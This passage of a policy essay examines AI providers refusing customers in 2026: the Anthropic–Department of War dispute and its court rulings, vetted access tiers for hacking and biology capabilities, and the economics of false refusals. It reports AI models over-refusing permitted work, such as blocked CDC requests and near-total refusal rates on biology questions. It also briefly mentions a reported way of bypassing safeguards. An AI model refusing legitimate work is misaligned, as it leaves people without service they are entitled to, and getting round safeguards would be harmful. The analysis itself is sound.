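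The companies have nonetheless noticed the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its even-handedness test during that campaign. A company that sells to the government has a reason to change the model it sells to everyone, because maintaining a separate version costs money.

The Federal Trade Commission has treated the subject as a consumer protection matter, and in early 2025 it asked the public for examples of technology platforms restricting people because of their speech or affiliations. Alliance Defending Freedom's *ADF submits comment to FTC outlining extensive examples of Big Tech censorship* (2025) argues that vague bans on "hate speech" or "misinformation" may be unfair to customers under the commission's existing law. Its examples concern social media, advertising and reviews. The argument could also apply to an AI company's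 usage policy, but it concerns vagueness, so a provider could answer it by stating its ban more precisely.

In 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, pursued several AI companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump low among recent presidents, and called this "censorship targeted at our President". Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* objects that, under a traditional reading of the First Amendment, such a ranking is none of the government's business. That seems right even if a court would not always treat a chatbot's output as speech. Nobody had been refused anything, and no neutral ranking of presidents exists for a company to supply.

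An early version of Texas's 2025 AI bill had a section on political viewpoint discrimination, but legislators removed it. The law they passed, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to build an AI system with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights, or with the intent of unlawfully discriminating against people on grounds such as race or religion. Political opinion is not one of those grounds, and the Constitution restrains governments, not companies, so a climate sceptic in Houston whom Claude turned away would probably have no claim. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

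Officials also disagree about the facts that a neutral model is supposed to respect. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency scrapped its formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the basis for its climate rules. DeSmog (2026), an outlet that tracks opposition to climate policy, reported that the administration discarded a report by its own panel of sceptical scientists at the same time. The government had changed its legal position without relying on the panel's science. That month Republican attorneys general demanded that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, withdraw a climate chapter written for judges. The Academies refused, according to RealClimate's *The Climate Science reference they don't want Judges to read* (2026).

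If a law required AI companies to follow the government's view of which questions are settled, the definition of misinformation would have changed that winter without any new evidence about the climate. A law that left the decision to the companies would keep things as they are. Courts could decide case by case, but they would need expert evidence to determine whether a model had refused someone because of a falsehood or an opinion.

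Governments elsewhere have gone further. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Foreign rules may also affect users in other countries. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. Timoneda cites an earlier result in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English. That gap is several times larger than any between American liberals and conservatives in the studies that compared refusals by user, except on abortion questions put to one model.

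## Governments as refused customers in 2026

The biggest dispute so far over an AI company's refusal of a lawful use was with the US government. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, use Claude for two purposes. Like any customer, the Department could buy from another company. It also declared Anthropic a national security risk and told its contractors to stop dealing with the company.

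### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The usage policy for these models was looser than the public one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

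These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. At the time, the Department did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

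That autumn, Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on the Department platform GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Department contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department. Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he said that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. His weapons objection resembles a manufacturer's warning that a product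 isn't fit for a particular use. His surveillance objection is largely a judgement that the law permits too much, which is much closer to what supporters of a fair access duty complain about.

Michael also had practical worries. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but having to phone a supplier during an operation is a real problem for an officer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not show what troubled the executive, and Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

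### The February deadline and the March designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept national defence contracts, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

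Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

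Anthropic received the formal designations on March 4. The Department used two statutes that Congress wrote mainly to guard against sabotage and spying. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary exclude a risky source from national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets any agency head exclude risky information technology from the agency's purchases and from the work contractors do for the agency.

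The section 3252 designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated March 2. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4 he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to bring two cases because Congress requires challenges to section 4713 exclusions to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against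 having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. The Department reaffirmed the designation on June 3, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026), and Anthropic challenged that decision too.

### The California ruling of August 27

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. The legal test was whether the government would have done the same without the public criticism, and she thought it would not. The restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

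The technical case against Anthropic had also narrowed. In March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during an operation. The government later abandoned that claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Department tests every new model and decides when to install it. Testing can miss a hidden flaw, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and it mostly cited Anthropic's public statements as evidence.

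Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Department had also broken the statute's procedures. It never told Congress which milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the rules require an intelligence official to make it. Lin also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security risk.

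Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also did not win a right to sell Claude to the military. Lin wrote that the Department remains free to choose its supplier, and her ruling doesn't stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling of September 25

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

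Katsas found "ample support" for the Department's view that Claude posed a risk the statute covers. Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over an overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

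The majority rejected the free speech claim because it concluded that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for favouring more regulation of AI. It also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

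Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", while Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

### Why two courts could disagree

| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
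| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures reviewed | Designation, president's ban, order to contractors | Designation only |
| Why the Department acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice | Too late | Prompt and fair |

Some of the disagreement comes from the statutes. An American company with a Top Secret clearance is hard to call an adversary, but it does count as a person, and Section 4713 covers a person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. If training a model to decline some tasks counts as manipulation, the clause covers Anthropic.

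That reading would also cover many other suppliers. Makers of colour photocopiers, for example, build them to block the copying of banknotes, and nobody considers this a supply chain threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described different threats. CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), objects that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

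The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded no statute authorised. An order that stops a caterer from using Claude can't protect a weapons system, so it looks like punishment and makes the other measures look like punishment too. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from the Department's own supply chain, which is easier to see as a buyer's decision. As for notice, section 4713 lets an agency act first in an emergency and hear the company afterwards, but Lin found no emergency.

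None of this explains why the courts disagreed about motive. Michael complains in the memorandum about both the contract terms and the press coverage, so it supports either account. The government's best argument is that the "any lawful use" policy dates only from January 2026, so its earlier tolerance is weak evidence of what it would do under the new policy. Anthropic would probably have lost the contract even if it had refused quietly. A quiet refusal would have been much less likely to lead to a government-wide ban and a boycott by every defence contractor, and on those measures Lin's account fits the evidence better. It is harder to say whether a quiet refusal would have led to the section 4713 designation.

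For now the section 4713 exclusion stands, so the Department's contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Department. Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban and the boycott, so other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in their other business. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

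### Permission to use a model and a model that obeys

The "any lawful use" term is in one way stricter than any of the old duties to serve, which let a railway refuse gunpowder. A supplier that signs it gives up the right to refuse any legal use, even one for which it thinks the model is unreliable. The customer initially decides what is legal. But the term binds only companies that want the contract. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic.

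The term is also narrower than it seems, because it covers what the company permits and not what the model does. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude was refusing some of its requests, although no contract clause barred the agency's work. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, whose safeguards were not designed for an agency that studies dangerous diseases. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

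The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to address such refusals directly in a contract clause it drafted in March 2026, under which an AI system "must not refuse" a request because of the contractor's discretionary policies. The clause applies to the model's answers, whereas every other access rule discussed so far applies to a company. A supplier therefore could not comply just by deleting a line from its usage policy, and might have to retrain the model or remove a classifier.

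Much would depend on the meaning of "discretionary". A refusal that a statute requires is plainly not discretionary. But no statute required Anthropic to block the CDC's questions, so on an ordinary reading that safeguard was discretionary, even if it was sensible for the general public. The word also fits badly with refusals that nobody at the company chose, such as a classifier's mistakes, which an agency would often be unable to distinguish from company policy.

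GSA revised the clause over the summer, and a version took effect on October 19. An agency in the CDC's position could treat a blocked request as a breach of contract if that version kept the ban on refusals. If it kept only a right to use the system for lawful purposes, the agency could make the request but would not be guaranteed an answer.

### When a buyer's terms work like regulation

Any large customer can insist on its own terms. A hospital can refuse to buy software that locks doctors out, and a supplier that won't accept that condition loses the sale. Anthropic would have had little to complain about if the Department had simply let the contract lapse, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

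A purchasing term differs from regulation mainly in how much the supplier loses by refusing. Anthropic stood to lose far more than the Department's business. It told the court that the measures together would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Penalties on that scale work much like a duty to serve, since a company can avoid them only by agreeing to supply the service.

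Lin made a similar distinction. Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or a buyer, but she held that this leeway did not apply here because the measures reached beyond the government's own contracts and made a public example of Anthropic. The government's lawyers agreed that the more lenient test covers only starting, keeping or ending contracts.

The order to contractors also resembles the alleged pressure on insurers in *Vullo*, which Lin cited for the point that the government can suppress speech by attacking a speaker's business relationships. Hegseth ordered private companies to drop a supplier, partly because of what the supplier had said. Six months earlier, the same administration had condemned banks for dropping customers because of the customers' politics.

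Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have imposed a more literal duty to serve, but he never did. Lin thought the threat contradicted the designation, because a company can't easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. A defender of the Department could reply that an essential supplier is dangerous if it reserves the right to refuse. That would support finding a second supplier, or perhaps compelling the first, but not telling a contractor such as an army base's caterer to stop using Claude.

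Section 4713 falls somewhere between a purchasing decision and a punishment. It covers only work done for the Department, including by subcontractors, and a buyer may reasonably care what goes into the things it buys. But it also attaches an official finding that the company is a national security risk, which a government would not need to make if it only wanted different terms.

### Who decides what is lawful

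The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, makes the best short case for the Department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review, and accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a supplier that stays inside the military's systems and "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology", because commanders then can't be sure what they have bought. Hegseth made the argument on democratic grounds, saying that the elected president and the American people, not technology executives, should decide how the country fights.

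This argument is strong against a supplier that decides case by case, but weaker against one that states two limits in advance, because the Department can plan around them. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it accepted that the Department makes military decisions. But if Michael's account of the telephone call for exceptions is accurate, Thayer's worry has some basis.

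Anthropic's supporters filed 15 outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit, while Thayer filed the only one for the Department. The supporters included retired military officers, former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The free speech group FIRE (2026) told the California court that upholding Anthropic's rights would protect all Americans. Trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and feared the same treatment for their own members. Several of these groups object to the punishment, so they would have reason to support Anthropic even if they disliked its two limits.

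The dispute also shows a weakness in lawfulness as a standard for access. When a gun shop says that its trade is legal, it is relying on a legislature's decision, which it can't change. But the Department is part of the government that writes the law. Its lawyers are the first to interpret the rules on surveillance, sometimes in secret, and a later administration can adopt a looser interpretation. People whose data an agency analyses may never find out, which makes it hard for them to go to court. An "any lawful use" term therefore gives the Department some influence over how much it is allowed to do.

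The Department's power to decide what is lawful is limited, because Congress and the courts can overrule it and the Constitution binds it in a way that it does not bind a gun shop. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, "any lawful use" would no longer include it, and every supplier would be in the same position. The dispute is over who should set limits while Congress has not acted. Amodei thought a supplier could, at least for its own product, while Hegseth thought the absence of a ban from Congress was permission enough.

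A legislature writing a fair access law for gun shops and payday lenders would have to decide whether public agencies could also invoke it. A law requiring AI companies to serve all customers for any lawful purpose would have obliged Anthropic to supply Claude for both the weapons and surveillance uses it refused. If the law had made an exception for uses a model can't perform safely, Anthropic could have defended its position on weapons with test results, but much of its objection to surveillance would have failed. Private customers need such a law more than the government does, since they can't threaten a supplier with the Defense Production Act.

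## Restricted access to dangerous capabilities in 2026

A hospital's security team and a criminal gang might both ask a model to look for weaknesses in the same software, and an AI company can't tell them apart from the request alone. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI therefore required customers to prove their identity before using some of their models' most dangerous capabilities, mainly in hacking and biology. Most of the people they turn away have probably done nothing wrong, but the companies have a much better reason to refuse them than disliking their industry.

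### Who can use Mythos

Mythos, the less restricted version of Anthropic's Fable model, costs the same as Fable, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but customers need approval to use it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Project Glasswing, the company's first access scheme, started in April with about 50 partners, including large technology and financial firms, and that Anthropic announced about 150 more in June. The aim was to let defenders fix important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

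Security workers can now apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | What Anthropic checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | Identity, the applicant's security work, account security | Two days |
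| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations only | As above, plus staff background checks and proof of professional testing | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | As above, plus an in-depth review with the US government | None |

An individual must show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. A competent firm that opened eight months ago could therefore fail to qualify. But the criteria concern skill and accountability, and they would not stop a gun shop's security staff from applying for Defense Access.

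Approved customers generally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can watch for misuse. They need separate approval to do security work for clients, and they can't yet sell a product that lets clients send their own requests to the model.

Rejected applicants can keep using the public models and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic emails applicants a decision or a request for more information, but does not promise reasons or an appeal. It also has "sole discretion" to narrow or withdraw access later if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

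Customers can get some of the benefit of Mythos without using it directly. Since August, businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to submit their own code to Claude Security, which uses Mythos to find weaknesses and suggest repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is much lower when customers receive only a finished result, because they can't steer the model towards an attack. A provider may therefore be able to offer this kind of service to applicants it finds too risky for direct access.

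Biologists have a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It had enrolled its first participants by September and now takes applications from researchers.

### OpenAI's version

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, too, was putting less emphasis on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who used them. Both individuals and organisations can apply for access. Most approved defenders get the ordinary model with looser safeguards, while a smaller group doing authorised test attacks can get a specialised one.

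OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists the factors in an access decision, including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor has little to do with danger. Two equally trustworthy applicants could get different answers because OpenAI considers one more useful. OpenAI could argue that every extra user adds a little risk, so it should ask for some public benefit in return. But the criterion would be hard to reconcile with a bank-style duty, and it favours large, well-known security firms over a school district that only wants to protect itself.

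OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* gives the company more freedom than Anthropic reserves for itself. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary to protect its services or its business. Buying a large subscription doesn't guarantee approval, and in its guidance OpenAI doesn't promise to explain rejections or hear appeals. Approved users can, however, ask the support team about a clearly defensive request that was blocked.

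The biology programmes are even narrower. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for vetted organisations, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. An independent biologist doesn't seem to qualify for either.

These decisions also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies now compete on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. Anthropic sells its own security product built on Mythos, so a security company that it turns away may have to use a weaker model to compete with it. Windsurf was in a similar position, but Anthropic can give a safety reason for restricting Mythos that it didn't have with Windsurf.

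### The evidence of misuse

The best recent evidence that criminals are using AI comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that on November 24 the agency described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were working faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. The agency attributed this largely to publicly available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or with access bought from "illegal API resellers", who sell the use of AI companies' models without permission.

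The illegal resale is a good reason for checking identities, because a provider that knows only a payment card and an email address can't tell who is using an account or how many people share it. The resale also explains why both companies forbid approved customers to pass on their access.

The rest of the report supports restriction less directly. Anthropic can't withdraw an open model that another developer has released. The NCSC also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. So the rise shows that ordinary AI makes ordinary attacks easier, but it isn't evidence that attackers have used or needed the skills Anthropic reserves for Mythos.

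The case for restricting those skills rests mostly on tests of what the models can do. OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level, and limited the most advanced features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In December the NCSC published a second warning about the progress of frontier models, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by only months, restricting a hacking skill mainly delays attackers' access to it. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix their software, but the argument for any particular restriction gets weaker as open models catch up.

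In biology, nearly all the evidence comes from tests and intelligence assessments. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex tasks and could give a malicious user abilities "they could not find anywhere else". It also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. However, Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5.1 did not reach the next risk level in the company's safety policy. The company gives no example of someone using its models to make a biological weapon, but this is a weak objection to restricting access because a single success could kill a great many people.

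### Anthropic's pause in November

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic went further and stopped releasing new frontier models to the public. The company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In the essay announcing this, Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He might extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

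The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic could apparently still give a new model to vetted customers. That would widen the gap between approved customers and everyone else, who would stay on Fable 5.2 or an older model. A fair access duty would probably not prevent the pause. Even the OCC's 2021 rule let banks choose which services to offer, and a company that withholds a model from everyone treats its customers alike. But if Anthropic gave the model to some security firms, a neutrality rule could require it to explain why others had to wait.

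Amodei also wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. A legislature that passed such a law and also imposed a duty to serve would need to say which prevails. Otherwise, a company could be sued for refusing a customer whom the other law barred it from serving.

The pause makes it more plausible that a duty to serve would delay releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked to avoid holding the model back for weeks or months. If a law had forbidden such broad blocks, Anthropic would quite likely have held back the whole model.

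### What lawful users lose

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable now passes most flagged questions about hacking to Opus 4.8 and those about biology to Opus 5, both weaker models. At first the biology classifier also flagged questions from people asking what their lab results or symptoms meant and from students learning biology. The August revision was meant to let most of these questions through. Fable still hands over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic accepts that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

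How much users lose by getting the weaker model depends on the question. It can probably explain a routine blood test well, but a drug researcher may lose much more. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while Opus 5 scored 29.0%.

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, comparing their scores also gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On one coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap between the 5.2 versions on the scientific research test was less than one percentage point. The safeguards would not affect the gun shop's stock list, and customers who rarely work on hacking or biology lose almost nothing.

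Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions is an average, so it doesn't show how much the most affected users lose. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two outside measurements from around that time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, went to the weaker model. Another firm, Vals AI, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. All three figures could be accurate, since a biologist might be blocked on almost every request and an accountant on none.

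Nobody seems to have published a false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. Anthropic reported an 85% improvement, but the starting rate is unknown. If the safeguards had blocked 20% of harmless biology questions, an 85% cut would leave 3%, but if they had blocked 2%, it would leave 0.3%. In August the company said that the revision cut all biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, but in September it said that the revision cut them by 85% for harmless elementary and medical questions. For hacking, it reported about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool, partly because it had decided to let Fable 5.1 look for software weaknesses.

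OpenAI has admitted that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Vetted access is supposed to solve this problem, but only for users who pass the vetting.

### Why most rejected applicants may be honest

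Most of the people refused by an accurate screen can still be honest. In a hypothetical example, 1,000,000 people apply to use a dangerous capability, and 100 of them are malicious. An automatic screen catches 99% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The screen refuses 99 of the 100 malicious applicants and 1% (9,999) of the 999,900 honest ones. Just under 1% of the 10,098 people refused are malicious, because honest applicants outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces most of the refusals. If 10,000 of the million applicants were malicious, the same screen would refuse 9,900 malicious people and 9,900 honest ones, so half of its refusals would be correct. A provider therefore can't tell how reliable its refusals are without some idea of how common malicious applicants are.

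Now suppose that a person individually reviews everyone the screen refused, and judges 95% of each group correctly:

| | Screen alone | Screen and second review |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants refused | 9,999 | 500 |
| Malicious applicants refused | 99 | 94 |
| Malicious applicants approved | 1 | 6 |
| Malicious share of those refused | 1% | 16% |

The second review gives access to about 9,500 honest people and lets in five more malicious ones, or roughly one for every 1,900. That tradeoff is probably good for a skill that mostly helps people find faults in their own software, but it might be terrible for one that helps someone make a pathogen more contagious. At an hour per application, the reviews would take about six employees working full-time for a year. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to.

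The benefit of a second review also depends on the reviewer learning something new. A reviewer who only rereads the application form will tend to repeat mistakes made in the first screening. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as a listing in a public registry, and such evidence would make a second review worthwhile.

Given these figures, one can infer very little about a person from a refusal, with or without a second review. A provider would be wrong to treat rejected applicants as suspects by closing their ordinary accounts or passing their names to other companies. It is much fairer to let them keep using the public models, as Anthropic does.

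### Giving reasons without helping evaders

Giving reasons for refusals would help many honest applicants. Rules such as the requirement that a firm be a year old produce the same result every time, whereas if the screen's mistakes were random, an honest person would almost certainly succeed by applying again. An applicant who doesn't know which rule caused the refusal may keep sending the wrong evidence.

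Malicious applicants can also use the reasons a provider gives for refusing them. If each application had an independent 1% chance of slipping past the screen, someone who applied every week for a year would have about a 41% chance of getting through at least once, even without any explanation. Real attempts aren't independent. A provider can lower the applicant's chances by keeping track of earlier applications and looking for links between them, but a detailed explanation raises those chances because the applicant learns what to change next time. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors already disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and that companies copying its models have used thousands of fake accounts. Anyone with that many accounts could compare the explanations they received and work out what the provider will approve.

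The conflict is limited because some reasons for refusal can be disclosed safely. Anthropic already publishes a list of the documents it asks for, so telling an applicant that a certificate has expired or that the names on two documents don't match reveals nothing secret. It is dangerous to reveal the grounds for a suspicion, such as what linked an account to a known attacker. A law could require providers to disclose problems with documents but let them withhold the grounds for suspicion. The EU's rule on refusing basic bank accounts works in much the same way.

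A provider could abuse the exception by calling every awkward reason a security matter. One remedy is to let an independent reviewer see the whole file and tell the applicant only whether the decision stands, not why. This works less well for individual blocks during a conversation, because there are too many to review.

### The June export order

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, which Anthropic wanted to keep selling. According to Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week*, the department had received a report that someone could bypass the safeguards and have a model identify weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

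Anthropic disputed the concern but disabled the models for all its customers, including Americans. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who had not seen the order, expected it to be based on export rules that also restrict foreign nationals inside the United States. Under such rules, Anthropic could not have complied by blocking only foreign internet addresses. If an American hospital employed a Canadian programmer, for example, Anthropic would have had to block that one person. Switching the models off was safer, much as banks had found it easier to drop whole industries during Operation Choke Point.

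The order ended within about three weeks. On June 29, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported mounting criticism of the White House's push for limits on the latest models. By around June 30, the government had lifted the export controls and Anthropic was preparing to restore Fable 5 worldwide, according to DIGIT. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, at first only for American organisations that the government had approved.

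A duty to serve would not have helped anyone that month. A gun shop using Fable 5 would have lost access along with everyone else, and no access law could sensibly penalise a company for obeying an export order. Hengesbaugh advised businesses to plan for a model to become unavailable and to consider building their systems around more than one.

The government has stayed involved in access decisions since then. It helps Anthropic review applications for the highest security tier, and in September Anthropic was still coordinating with it on offering Mythos 5.1 outside the United States. An applicant has only a contract to rely on if Anthropic alone decides to refuse it. If Anthropic refuses because an official objected, the applicant might be able to demand notice and a hearing under the Constitution, as Anthropic did in its dispute over military contracts. The applicant would first have to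 find out that an official was involved.

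## Possible access rules tested on five refused customers

At the end of 2026, an American business that an AI company refuses has little to rely on beyond its contract and civil rights laws such as California's. Legislators who want to change this can choose among several rules, from a duty to give reasons to full common carriage. These rules would protect quite different customers. Consider five, each lawful where it operates:

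- A gun retailer wants advertising copy for rifles, but the provider's policy excludes firearms dealers.
- A group that disputes mainstream climate science has an account, but the model won't help to design its website.
- An adult content company wants explicit stories and help with its billing, and the provider closes its account.
- A security-testing firm wants a model without the usual limits on hacking. Its staff are competent, but the firm is eight months old and the provider requires a year.
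- An accounting firm in Singapore wants help with spreadsheets. A Chinese manufacturer owns 60% of it, and the provider refuses all companies with majority Chinese ownership.

### Who proposes each rule

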